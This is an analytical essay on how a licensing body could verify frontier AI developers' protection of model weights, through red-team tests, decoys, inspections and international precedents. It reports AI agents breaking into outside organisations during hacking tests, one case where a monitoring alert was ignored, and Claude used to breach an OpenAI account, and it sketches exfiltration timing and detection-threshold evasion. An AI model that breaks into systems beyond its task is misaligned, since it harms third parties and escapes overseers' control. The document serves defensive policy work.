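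A reviewer who judged only by outcomes would not need to see a network diagram, so a leak from the licensing body's files would do less damage. The applicant could also replace a weak measure without asking permission. But a record of no known breaches is evidence of good security only if capable people have tried to get in and someone would have noticed if they had succeeded.

### Where outcome evidence comes from

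Red-team testers work towards an agreed goal, such as copying a file out of the weight enclave. They can combine several small weaknesses into a single attack, whereas auditors mostly check controls one at a time. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI was working with the security company SpecterOps on continuous test attacks against its corporate, cloud and production systems. To interpret the result of such a test, a reviewer needs to know the testers' goal, starting access, time and budget.

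Decoys, which are cheaper, are files that nobody has a legitimate reason to open, so any attempt to open one sets off an alarm. Suppose the applicant stores 40 real checkpoints alongside 10 fakes that look identical. An intruder who copies one file at random has a 20% chance of picking a fake, and one who copies five has a 69% chance of picking at least one. But an engineer who knows which files are real would never touch a fake, so a year without an alarm could mean that there was no thief or that the thief knew which files to avoid. The reviewer can get some idea of how good the decoys are by asking how often red-team testers opened them.

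Many technology companies also pay outsiders who report flaws. OpenAI raised its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* (2025). A confirmed report is solid evidence that a flaw existed, but a lack of reports is much weaker evidence of safety. Few skilled people may have looked, and no reward programme invites outsiders to test security by bribing staff or physically breaking in.

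Detection and response times matter because an intrusion does less harm if staff stop it before the weights leave. At 1 megabyte per second, a thief who had compressed the applicant's model tenfold would need 2.3 days to send it out. Detection can take about three times that long. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI didn't find out until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

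A quick alarm isn't enough either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents during a test, but the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. This suggests that the reviewer should ask how long staff take to cut an intruder off, counted from the start of the intrusion. The episode doesn't measure how well OpenAI guards its weights, because it involved the company's own agents in a test.

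The reviewer should ask for the detection time for every test intrusion, not an average. If staff stopped nine intrusions after an hour each and the tenth after ten days, the average would be about 25 hours, well under 2.3 days, but one intruder in ten would have stolen the model. An applicant might also leave out intrusions that staff never noticed, because they have no detection time.

Incident history is the last source of evidence, and the public record is incomplete. The Blaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023* reports, citing other outlets, that OpenAI's executives chose not to publicise an April 2023 breach because the hacker hadn't accessed information about customers or partners. A licensing body could demand the full log in confidence, but a company that looks harder for intruders will find more of them, so an applicant with 12 recorded intrusions may be safer than one with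 none. If the body punished high counts, applicants would have a reason to stop looking for intruders.

### How financial regulators test banks

The Bank of England introduced CBEST, a scheme for testing important financial firms, in 2014. Supervisors and the firm first agree which services to target, such as payments. A threat intelligence company then researches who might attack the firm and how, and writes realistic scenarios. Testers act out those scenarios against the firm's live systems. Only a small control group inside the firm knows about the exercise, so the security staff have to treat the intrusion as real. The control group can halt the test if something important is about to break. Afterwards the firm and its supervisors agree on repairs.

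The European Central Bank and the EU's national central banks published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. DORA, an EU law on digital resilience in finance, now requires such tests for the firms that authorities select, usually at least once every three years. The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks. Testers can't wait a year for somebody to make a mistake, as real attackers can, so the control group may give them a *leg-up*, such as an ordinary employee's password. The testers can then try the inner defences even if the outer ones hold.

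Under DORA, the authority receives a summary of the findings, the bank's repair plan and documents showing that the test followed the rules. The testers give their full report to the bank, including the route they took and the flaws they used. Officials who supervise the test may learn some of this too, but the formal record doesn't depend on it. The authority then confirms in writing that the bank carried out a proper test, so that authorities in other EU countries needn't repeat it. A licensing body with many member states would want a similar arrangement.

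A bank can receive this written confirmation even if the testers reached all their targets, and CBEST has no pass mark either. That makes sense for a supervisor who wants to improve a bank that is already open. A licensing body, however, has to approve or refuse, which gives an applicant a much stronger reason to hide a bad result. CBEST supervisors also take part throughout, from choosing targets to following up on repairs, so they learn a good deal about the bank's defences.

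### Mock assaults at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission starts from a *design basis threat*, an official description of the attackers that a nuclear power plant must be able to defeat. It covers their numbers, weapons and skills, and the commission keeps the details secret. The commission evaluates mock assaults at each plant at least once every three years.

Inspectors first study the plant's defences and work through possible attacks on paper. A trained team then tries to reach and disable a set of equipment whose loss could damage the nuclear fuel. Guards and attackers carry weapons that fire laser pulses, so umpires can tell who hit whom. If the assault exposes a serious weakness, the plant must add temporary protection immediately and then make a permanent repair.

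The commission's inspectors read the plant's security plan and watch the mock attack, while the public gets only a summary. The official attacker is the part worth borrowing, because a plant can't improve its result by choosing weak opponents. RAND's grades could serve the same purpose for a training licence.

The exercises have weaknesses that a licensing body should try not to copy. Plant staff know the date in advance, partly because a second group of guards has to protect the real plant during the mock battle, so the results probably show the guards at their most alert. In 2004 the US Government Accountability Office also questioned the mock attackers' independence, because the company that supplied them guarded about half the plants.

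### What a run of clean tests can prove

Suppose five red teams attack the applicant's enclave and all of them fail. If a team of this quality has a chance *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that all five fail is (1 − *p*)⁵. At 95% confidence, the reviewer can rule out only values of *p* that make this chance less than 5%, which are those above about 45%.

| Clean tests in a row | Highest success rate still possible | Chance, at that rate, that at least one of five later attempts succeeds |
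|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 10 | 26% | 78% |
| 30 | 10% | 39% |
| 60 | 5% | 22% |
| 150 | 2% | 10% |

The sample attestation for this applicant assumed up to five OC4 operations in a year. As the last column shows, even 30 clean tests would still be consistent with a 39% chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds.

These figures are the worst cases consistent with the test results, not estimates. After five tests in which no team succeeded, someone who had initially considered every success rate equally likely would give a sixth team a 1-in-7 chance of success. A reviewer might reasonably use that estimate to compare two applicants, but the worst case deserves more weight when a theft can't be undone.

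Independent tests are also hard to get. The results of thirty attempts by one team with one set of tools mostly reflect what that team and those tools can do. If the tenth attempt succeeds and the applicant fixes the flaw, the count strictly speaking restarts at zero, because the first nine attempts tested a system that still had the flaw.

Faithfully imitating one OC4 operation would take 100 people a year and could cost $10 million. Thirty imitations would cost $300 million and use 3,000 person-years of very scarce labour. Testing one stage of an attack is far cheaper. The body could assume that the attacker has already got into the enclave, and test only whether they can send the file out before staff stop them. Each test might take only a few days, so the body could afford 30, but they would support a narrower claim.

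All these figures hold only for attackers no better than the testers. If a state agency has a zero-day that the testers lack, its chance of success could still be 90% after any number of clean tests. Attackers also improve between tests. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (December 2026) relayed US officials' suspicions that hackers tied to China had used an AI tool called Artex against several government agencies. The hackers allegedly got into sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use. A clean test from before such tools existed is weak evidence of security against an attacker who has one.

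### The Hacktron intrusion at OpenAI

One successful attack can be more informative than 30 failures, as three security researchers at Hacktron, a small company that tests software, showed in September 2026. They used Anthropic's Claude to get into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they also reached an OpenAI discussion forum and obtained information about where the company keeps its source code. Hacktron says it went from the first discovery to accessing an OpenAI code repository in less than 72 hours.

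The researchers reported the intrusion, and OpenAI responded promptly. According to Kanchwala's *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (2026), the researchers had spent less than $3,000 on AI and received a $6,500 reward.

This was a small operation by RAND's measures. It cost well under the $10,000 available to an OC2 attacker, and three people working for three days is less labour than one person working for several weeks. The 72 hours exclude any time the researchers spent searching before their first discovery. Still, a reviewer who saw only the outcome would know that a cheap route into part of OpenAI had existed.

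The intrusion does not show that an OC2 attacker could steal OpenAI's weights. Neither account says the researchers reached the weights, and a company can guard its weights much better than its code. The intrusion is stronger evidence about the security of algorithmic secrets, many of which are in code. A reviewer judging OpenAI would also want to know whether its staff had noticed anything before Hacktron told them.

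OpenAI now has a partnership with Hacktron to find flaws in its systems, according to a notice on the company's website above Pedhapati's *How an OpenAI Model Hacked Hugging Face*. The partnership is sensible, since Hacktron's people have shown they can get in, but it means a licensing body should choose someone else to test OpenAI.

### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level that should stop criminals but not skilled state hackers. Faisal attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

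Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. It isn't certain that RAND carried them out, because *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) says only that RAND wrote the standards the assessors used. Reuters could not verify the *Financial Times* report. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) also reports the rating inconsistently, placing both companies "at or below" Level 3 in the text but below Level 3 in the summary.

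Anthropic's objection is fair but incomplete. Outsiders can study incidents, published policies and the accounts of former staff, but they can't check how many people can open the weights or whether a second approval is really required. Those facts could decide whether a company reaches SL3. However, a lack of access can hide weaknesses as easily as strengths. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after reading material the company had withheld from the public.

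The objection also doesn't support a rating of SL4, since Anthropic itself says its protections don't have to stop state attackers with new zero-days. The remaining dispute is whether the companies fully reach SL3. The reports don't settle this, and it is the point that matters for an applicant that needs SL3 to get its licence. Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes mentions any test attacks, so a reviewer should treat the ratings as informed opinion.

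### Thefts that leave no trace, and tests that are too easy

A log of past incidents omits thefts that nobody detected, so an empty log does not show that no theft occurred. Fortune (2026) reported that when Anthropic contacted the three organisations that its Claude models had broken into during tests, two said they had not previously detected the activity. Until then, either could have told a regulator in good faith that it knew of no such intrusion. Red-team exercises avoid this problem because the testers know what they did even if the defenders noticed nothing.

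A new facility has no security record. The applicant's record at its old sites gives some evidence of its staff's habits, but the enclave, the host and the outbound limit would all be new. A reviewer who insisted on a long record would have to refuse every new facility, including those designed to be much safer than the old ones.

Applicants can also make their defences look stronger by selecting which results to submit or by restricting the tests. If testers would get through an applicant's defences 30% of the time, the applicant could quietly commission 20 tests, get about 14 clean results and submit the best five. Or it could forbid testers from telephoning staff, entering the building or touching the host's equipment. Each restriction might have a respectable reason, such as safety or the host's contracts with other customers, but together they could limit testers to the one part of the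 system that the applicant had prepared.

### Tests set by the licensing body

The obvious remedy is for the licensing body to set the tests. Developers already let official testers attack some of their systems. OpenAI, for example, says it has worked with CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, to find security flaws in products such as ChatGPT Agent. But testing a product's security is different from letting officials try to steal the model weights, a company's most valuable file.

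The hypothetical applicant plans to rehearse from May to July 2027 with a 2-terabyte file of random numbers in the enclave. The rehearsal is the best time for testers to attack, because they can't damage a training run or steal a real model. The body could generate the file itself from a secret seed that it keeps at its offices. If testers claimed to have stolen the file, the body would ask them for ten small blocks chosen at random, regenerate those blocks from the seed and compare the two sets. Testers with only half the file would have about a 0.1% chance of holding all ten. The reviewer would learn whether the theft had worked without learning how.

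A programme for the three months might look like this:

| What the testers start with | What they attempt | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Steal the file by any permitted route in 12 weeks | 1 |
| An ordinary employee's account | Reach the enclave | 10 |
| A host technician's pass | Carry out a disk that holds part of the file | 10 |
| Control of one server in the enclave | Send the file out before staff stop them | 30 |

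For each trial, the reviewer would receive the testers' goal, the access they started with, the time and money they spent, how far they got, and when staff noticed and stopped them. The applicant and the testers would keep the methods confidential, except for any details the body decides its own specialists must see.

The body would choose and pay the testers, as it would the auditors, but it would use several firms and draw the test dates at random. It would register each trial before it began, so that nobody could drop a bad result afterwards. If the testers succeeded in any trial, the applicant would have to repair the flaw and face a new set of trials for that stage. This could delay the training run by months, and applicants would complain. But without this rule, an applicant could fix the one hole that testers happened to find and count the failure as a pass.

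Testing puts the host in an awkward position because it has other customers in the building and its country's laws may treat an unauthorised test as a crime. The testers would need written permission from the host and perhaps from its government, which might refuse to let foreigners probe a local data centre. If the host put some shared systems off limits, the reviewer should assume that an attacker could get through them, and should have the testers start from the other side.

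How much the testing would prove depends on the security level the applicant needs. Ten experienced testers working for 12 weeks are close to an OC3 operation in size and skill, so if they failed to get the file out, that would be fairly good evidence for SL3, at least against criminals equipped like the testers. It would be poor evidence for SL4, because the testers' 120 person-weeks are about 2% of the labour in an OC4 operation. The reviewer could reject a claim to SL4 at once if the testers got the file out, but otherwise would still have to find out how the defence is built.

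## What inspectors can verify on site

The licensing body can send inspectors to see how the applicant's defence is built. They can quickly see whether a protected room has a solid ceiling, but they could spend two weeks on site without learning that a technician works for a foreign intelligence service. Before they travel, the reviewer should break the applicant's plan into specific claims and decide which ones a visit could test. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could likewise turn broad goals for AI into concrete, checkable claims.

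### Claims that inspectors can check directly

For some claims, inspectors need little more than drawings, a torch and a stopwatch.

| Claim | How to check it | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier | Compare the rooms with the drawings, lifting ceiling tiles and floor panels | A finished surface hides a gap |
| The two doors of an entrance never open together | Try to open both, on mains and on backup power | Staff wedge a door open after the visit |
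| Guards answer an alarm within five minutes | Set one off without warning and time them | The host puts extra guards on duty that week |
| Data cables follow the declared routes | Trace each cable from end to end | Somebody adds a cable the next day |
| The enclave has no undeclared outside connections | Unplug the declared ones and see whether any machine can still reach outside | A hidden line stays inactive during the test |
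| The visitor log is complete | Compare it with camera footage, badge records and repair tickets | One person can edit all four |
| Staff follow the two-person rule | Watch a shift, then ask one employee to try alone | People take more care when somebody is watching |

Inspectors need to count the glass fibres in each cable, because each pair can serve as a separate connection. A single cable can contain 144 fibres, so a site with three cables may have more than 200 connections to the outside. Inspectors should count the fibres at both ends of each cable, including any that the applicant describes as spare.

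### Claims that need instruments or samples

Inspectors can test an AI chip's identity by sending it a fresh random number and checking that it signs the number correctly with its built-in key. Software could do this for all 20,000 of the applicant's chips in an afternoon. However, the test is reliable only if the keys have stayed secret. Scher and Thiergart describe the same problem with chips that report their own location, since anyone who extracted a chip's key could fake the report.

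Inspectors should examine some chips by hand and compare them with the manufacturer's records. Suppose they examine 300 of 20,000 chips at random. If 200 of the 20,000 don't match the records, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only ten don't match, the chance is 14%. A hand sample can therefore reveal large-scale substitution but will probably miss a few altered chips.

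To check firmware, inspectors compare the fingerprint of each machine's firmware with the approved one. A compromised machine might report a false fingerprint, so on a few machines they should attach their own reader to the memory chip and copy the firmware directly. They could still approve an insecure machine if the approved firmware has a flaw that nobody has found.

The limit on outgoing data is easier to test. Inspectors send a 10-gigabyte file of random numbers out of the enclave and time the transfer with their own meter. At 1 megabyte per second, it should take about 2 hours and 47 minutes. Some devices allow short bursts above their limit, so a test lasting a few seconds could give a rate that is too high or too low. Inspectors should send data over every outgoing connection at once to measure the total rate. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could check a related limit without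 seeing any of the developer's code. That limit stops separate groups of chips from training a model together. The most likely problem with either limit is that somebody raises it after the inspectors leave.

To test shielding against radio emissions, a specialist places a transmitter inside the shielded area and a receiver outside, then measures how much of the signal gets through at various frequencies. The specialist should also measure emissions while the computers are working hard, since idle machines may give off different signals. Shielding that passes can still leak at an untested frequency, or start to leak when a door seal wears out or a builder drills a hole for a pipe.

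### Claims that a visit can't settle

Inspectors can confirm that the applicant screened its staff, but not that the staff are loyal. Inspectors can also interview employees in private and tell them how to report concerns later. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking a wide range of claims. These methods depend on an honest employee noticing something wrong, and a recruited spy will give the expected answers. An interviewer may also mistake a nervous engineer for a disloyal one.

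Tampering before delivery is almost as hard to find. Inspectors could take a sample of critical parts and repeat the X-rays and other tests that the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires. But an X-ray may miss a small change to a chip's circuits, and an attacker may need to alter only a handful of parts, which a sample could miss. The standard warns that somebody who modified a chip during manufacture could install a backdoor that bypasses all other defences.

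Inspectors also can't rule out copies of the weights elsewhere. They can compare the training system's record of saved checkpoints with the stored files and deletion records, which may reveal a forgotten copy. But a drive holding the whole model would fit in a coat pocket, and anyone who copied the weights secretly would have tried to leave no record. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* notes that computations leave no physical traces, so inspectors visiting a data centre will struggle to tell what its chips have been used for.

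The reviewer should record all three claims as "not established", however well the rest of the visit goes. A tidy inventory and impressive physical security can easily create confidence in the whole site, including in things nobody checked.

### Nuclear security missions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long sent foreign experts to examine security at sensitive sites. A country can ask for a mission from the agency's International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). The experts compare the country's laws and practices with the international convention on protecting nuclear material and with the IAEA's own guidance, including the recommendations known as INFCIRC/225. The fifth revision of those recommendations was the first to cover computer security. The agency carried out 63 missions in 40 countries between 1996 and 2014, according to its *International Physical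 Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS) Guidelines* (2014).

The IAEA chooses the team with the host country's consent. A mission to Romania, for example, included experts from eight countries and one IAEA official, and visited a nuclear power plant and a fuel plant, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *International experts assess Romania's nuclear security*. A team usually spends ten working days in the country reading documents, interviewing officials and operators, and watching how people work. The members compare findings every evening and later discuss a draft with the host, mainly to correct misunderstandings.

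The rules on secrecy favour the host. It decides how much sensitive information to share, and the experts sign confidentiality agreements. Before the team leaves, an IAEA official collects all the sensitive material and destroys or returns it. The agency keeps one copy of the final report, gives the host another, and shows it to nobody else without the host government's permission.

IPPAS gives advice and does not license anything. The IAEA states that a mission is "not a regulatory inspection", and the host may ignore the recommendations. The team may lack the time or access to judge whether a site's defences would work, because that requires secret information such as how long each barrier would delay an intruder. The process takes nine to twelve months, so sites always know in advance that a mission is coming.

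A licensing body could copy the mixed teams, evening meetings and discussion of a draft from advisory missions, but it would need different powers. Its inspectors must be able to come without an invitation and see what they need, and a refusal must have consequences. If an applicant offers a favorable report from an advisory mission, the reviewer should ask which rooms the team entered and what the host withheld.

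### Managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, allows inspections that the inspected country did not request. Inspectors may have to enter a factory with trade secrets or a military site with secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, so the convention provides for *managed access*. The inspected country may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict sample analysis to whether particular chemicals are present, or ask inspectors to choose a set number of buildings at random to inspect. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden item doesn't break the rules.

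The applicant's host has other customers in the building and could cover their cabinets, since inspectors do not need to see inside a cabinet to check that no cable runs from it into the enclave. The applicant could also provide a device that compares a machine's firmware with the approved version and reports only whether the two match. Both sides would need to test the device beforehand, because whoever programmed it could make it always report a match.

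The applicant should not be allowed to cover anything that touches the weights or crosses the enclave's boundary during an inspection. If it won't let inspectors look into a duct that enters the enclave, the reviewer should assume the duct contains an undeclared connection until the applicant proves otherwise.

The convention's short-notice *challenge inspections* are a less encouraging precedent. When one member requests an inspection of another, the inspected country may get only 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It then has up to 108 hours to let the team into the site, so five days can pass before inspectors get inside. An engineer could delete an extra checkpoint in seconds, whereas five days may not be enough to remove every trace of a chemical from a factory. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, probably because a request amounts to a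 public accusation. The licensing body could avoid that problem by making short-notice visits routine for every licence holder.

### Who approves a secure room

ODNI, the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, sets the rules for rooms that hold the country's most sensitive intelligence. Its directive *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), usually called ICD 705, forbids agencies to use such a room until an accrediting official has approved it. An accrediting official who thinks a room should be exempt from a rule must ask somebody else to grant the exemption.

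The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020) recommend agreeing on security plans with the accrediting official before anyone designs the building, orders materials or signs contracts. They also warn that ready-made rooms advertised as meeting the rules may not meet them.

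Under ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2016), the official or a delegate then inspects the finished room and reads the construction and operating documents, while a certified specialist checks the protection against radio emissions. The approval letter lists any exemptions, including which rules the room doesn't meet and when it should meet them. The agency must re-evaluate the room at least every five years and approve it again after major alterations or a change in the threat. A 2022 revision added expiry dates to some approvals, according to a summary by the vendor Adamo Security, *What’s different in ICS 705-02, released in early 2022*.

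Five years would be far too long for a training site, because the host might replace the network equipment several times in that period. The early involvement and some of the questions are worth copying. ODNI's *SCIF Pre Construction Checklist* asks whether the government or the contractor controls the whole building, including space that foreign nationals occupy. The hypothetical applicant controls only the part it rents.

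The SL5 standard borrows these building rules but lets the company's own chief security officer or site security manager give the approval. In the government's system, the site security manager helps plan the room, and an accrediting official from the responsible agency approves it. The standard would let one person do both jobs. In *Open Questions*, the task force asks whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

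The company's security chief has some advantages over an outsider. The chief is there every day, knows where the old cables run, and may lose the job if somebody steals the weights. Much of the work, such as measuring how well a wall blocks radio signals, also requires little judgment. But the chief answers to executives who want training to begin on time, and may have designed the defences. Outsiders would also never hear if the chief refused approval and then granted it under pressure. In 2019 the US defence department's inspector general found that some contractors that had vouched for their own compliance lacked basic protections.

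Self-certification gives a reviewer little independent assurance. It is still worth requiring, because it produces a detailed list of claims that inspectors can test and makes a named person answerable for them. An international body couldn't fully rely on government accreditation either, because the host government could approve a building knowing that its own intelligence agency had a way in. The body would therefore want to send its own inspectors as well.

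### Three inspections of the applicant

The hypothetical applicant's first inspection would have two parts. In April 2027, two inspectors would spend two days photographing the shielding, pipes and ducts before builders cover them. Eight inspectors would come for eight working days in August, after the rehearsal with the dummy file and before training starts in September. They would compare the finished rooms with the April photographs, trace the cables, set off an alarm at night and test the chips and the outbound limit. They would also visit the offline store and the offices where staff approve access to the weights.

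The most useful product of this visit is a *baseline*, a record of how the site looked when it passed. It would include the chips' serial numbers, the firmware fingerprints and the number of fibres leaving the enclave. Inspectors would put numbered seals on the device that limits outgoing data and on the duct covers. The visit would provide good evidence that the defences exist and work, but little evidence about the staff's habits, because the enclave would contain no weights and everyone would have had months to prepare.

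The second inspection would take place on an agreed date in early November, about halfway through the run. Six inspectors would spend five days comparing the site with the baseline. By then technicians would have opened about 420 servers for repairs. The inspectors would choose 20 of those repairs and trace each one through the repair ticket, the visitor log, the camera footage and the record of what happened to the old part. They would account for the roughly 20 checkpoints saved by then by comparing file fingerprints, which doesn't require opening the files. They would also talk privately to people on the night shift.

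This adds evidence of how people behave under pressure. Engineers who are behind schedule have reasons to skip a second approval or leave an emergency account open. Some tests would have to wait for a planned pause, since unplugging the enclave's connections during the run might interrupt work on 20,000 chips.

For the third inspection, the body would draw a date at random and give 24 hours' notice. Four inspectors would spend two days on site, first checking whatever staff could hide fastest. They would go straight to the protected rooms to see who was there, whether anyone had wedged a door open and which cables were plugged in. They could leave the access logs until the afternoon, provided that staff couldn't alter them without leaving a trace, and inspect the walls the next day.

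Inspectors who visit at short notice see something closer to an ordinary day. Suppose guards ignored the two-person rule on 30 days of a 120-day run. An inspection on one random day would have a 25% chance of catching them, and inspections on three random days would have a 58% chance. These figures assume that guards don't start following the rule when given 24 hours' notice. The possibility of a visit may also improve behaviour on days without one.

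The host's government could undermine a surprise inspection by holding the inspectors at the airport, so it should issue visas and permission to enter the site before training begins. The licence could also require the run to pause if inspectors were still waiting 24 hours after they arrived in the country. An unfriendly government might then stop a foreign company's run by delaying a passport check, so the body would need to be able to lift the pause within a day if the applicant was not at fault.

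### Between visits

Inspectors would be on site for only seven days of the run. AI Frontiers explains that nuclear inspectors can decide how often to visit by estimating how long a country would need to make enough material for a weapon. For the applicant, the equivalent period is the 2.3 days a thief would need to send out a compressed copy of the model, and no inspectorate could visit that often.

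Instruments could cover some of the gap. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes power meters and bandwidth monitors that detect tampering and send their readings to a distant office. A bandwidth monitor on the enclave's outgoing connections would show within minutes that somebody had raised the limit. It couldn't show what the chips were calculating or detect someone carrying out a disk in a pocket. Experts disagree about whether hardware of this general kind could work between rival states. Their views range from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

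The body could instead station people at the company. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the other country's leading AI companies, where they could read code, messages and work logs but not change anything. The proposal is meant for enforcing limits on AI development and would give inspectors far more access than they need to check weight security. A smaller version might place two resident inspectors at the enclave, with access to its door records and traffic figures. They would notice changes that visitors miss, but after a year of working alongside the staff they might become less willing to report them.

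### The visit as a security risk

An inspection brings outsiders and their electronic equipment into rooms designed to keep both out. Nevo lists the malicious placement of portable devices among the ways to attack an AI company, and an inspector would have good opportunities to leave one behind. The inspector might do this unknowingly if an intelligence agency had tampered with their meter on its way to the site.

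Inspectors usually leave phones, watches and laptops outside as a precaution. They still need instruments, and neither side should have to trust the other's. If the applicant supplied the meters, it could adjust them to give good readings. The licensing body could instead bring two identical sets in sealed cases. The applicant would choose one for the inspectors to use, and would take the other apart itself. The set they used would stay in the building afterwards, because its memory might contain sensitive data.

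Inspectors also remember what they see, and their governments may later ask them about it, which is one reason to show them no more than they need. Escorts can plan the inspectors' route, turn off screens and cover the names of other customers. The SL5 standard also requires staff to log everything an escorted visitor does. Even a count of the chips could be sensitive, since the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that basic facts such as location and computing capacity may reveal other strategic information.

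Destroying or returning sensitive notes, as the IAEA does, would protect the applicant, but nobody could then check a disputed finding. It would be better to keep the notes and photographs at the site in a safe that needs two keys, one held by the applicant and the other by the licensing body. The inspectors would take away a short list of each claim, the test they used and the result.

Applicants and their governments will want a say in who inspects the site. IPPAS lets the host approve each member of the team, but in a licensing scheme that would allow a host to reject the most skilled inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets countries object to names on a standing list, but they can't remove anyone from a team after receiving notice of an inspection. The licensing body should adopt that rule, which leaves time to vet inspectors without giving the site a last-minute veto.

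An attacker who knows the date of a visit also knows when guards will expect unfamiliar faces and when the most trusted employees will be busy as escorts, so few people at the licensing body should know it. If a visit is made at short notice, an impostor could claim to be an inspector and rely on staff having little time to check. The site should therefore hold photographs of every approved inspector and confirm each visit through a contact agreed months earlier, never through a telephone number in the notice. The host should postpone deliveries and routine repairs until the inspectors have gone. Staff should then search every room the inspectors entered and change any door codes they might have seen.

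## Assessing defences without learning how to defeat them

Advisers, like inspectors, may remember what they see. To judge whether a defence would stop a state agency, the reviewer needs advice from people who know how such agencies attack, and most of those people work for one or used to. The file they would read is full of *exploitable detail*, information that would reduce the resources an attack needs or make it more likely to succeed.

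### Reviewers with a reason to steal

Only a handful of institutions can mount an OC5 operation, so only a handful of governments can say with much confidence whether a defence would stop one. Any of them might want the applicant's model. If a government's experts find a flaw in the enclave and report it, the government loses a way to steal the model. Governments already have to choose whether to disclose the zero-days they find or keep them secret. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. Manufacturers had already fixed some of the others, and the agency kept the rest secret for reasons of national security.

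A reviewing state that wants the weights gains by reading the file and again by voting to approve a weak defence, while one that only wants to hold back a rival's company gains by rejecting a strong defence. Weak security has been approved before. In 2006 the American standards agency NIST approved a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. A year later, researchers showed that whoever had chosen two of its constants could predict its output. NIST withdrew it after documents leaked in 2013 pointed to a deliberate weakness.

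A careful review could therefore leave the weights less safe. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 10% for the reviewing state and 20% for everyone else combined. The review leads to repairs that cut everyone else's chance to 10%, but the reviewing state learns enough from the file to raise its own chance to 30%. The chance of at least one theft rises from 28% to 37%. If the reviewing state had seen so little that its chance rose only to 12%, the overall chance would have fallen to about 21%. These invented figures illustrate why the licensing body should care about how much each reviewer learns as well as how many faults the review finds.

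Some proposals for international oversight recognise the danger. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, warn that states may try to use a monitoring organisation to gain access to frontier developers' technology. Scher and Thiergart assume throughout that the people trying to defeat an agreement's checks work for well-resourced states. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concedes that even published research on verification could guide evaders.

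### Kerckhoffs's principle

One reply is that a good defence shouldn't depend on keeping its design secret. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works. Only the key, a short secret that its users can replace if it leaks, has to stay hidden. *Kerckhoffs's principle* is now standard in cryptography. Anyone can read how the common cipher AES works, but this hardly helps a thief, because its longest keys have 2^256 possible values.

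On this view, the applicant could publish its whole plan, and outside experts would find the faults for free. A state agency might learn the design anyway by recruiting an engineer, so the applicant should design its defences as if that had already happened. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to test attacks in *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July. They suggest that testers imitating an OC5 operation should start with an insider's credentials, access to the building and full knowledge of the system.

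Some of the applicant's defences would survive publication. A thief who knows that the enclave can send out only 1 megabyte per second still needs 2.3 days to remove a compressed copy. But much of a security plan has nothing like a key:

- A guard schedule tells a thief when to come. The host could draw patrol times at random each night, which would make the latest draw a kind of key, but it can't do the same with the number of guards or the distance they have to run.
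- Staff names tell a foreign agency whom to bribe or threaten. A company can replace a leaked key, but it can't give its 20 most trusted engineers new identities.
- An unpatched flaw is usable as soon as somebody reads about it, while the repair may take weeks to reach 2,500 servers.
- A detection rule tells a thief what to avoid. If an alarm goes off when a connection sends out more than 10 gigabytes in a day, a thief who sends 9 can remove a 200-gigabyte compressed copy in a little over three weeks without setting it off.

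Designing for an attacker who knows everything is good engineering, but it doesn't justify giving an attacker the file. Recruiting a spy costs money, takes months and may fail, whereas a state reviewing the file would get the same information free. The principle is more useful for asking the applicant which measures would still work if a thief had read about them. If hardly any would, the plan is weak regardless of who reads it.

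### Sorting the security file

The answers also help to decide who should see what.

| Part of the file | Who should see it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Level claimed, attackers assumed, expiry date | All member states | Hardly helps a thief |
| Outbound limit, encryption and login methods | All member states | They work even if a thief knows them |
| Results of attack tests, without the methods | All member states, after repairs | Earlier release would mark the site as an easy target |
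| Floor plans, cable routes, shielding measurements | A few vetted specialists, on site | Useful to a thief for years, because nobody can move a wall quickly |
| Suppliers and firmware versions | A few vetted specialists, on site | They show what to tamper with |
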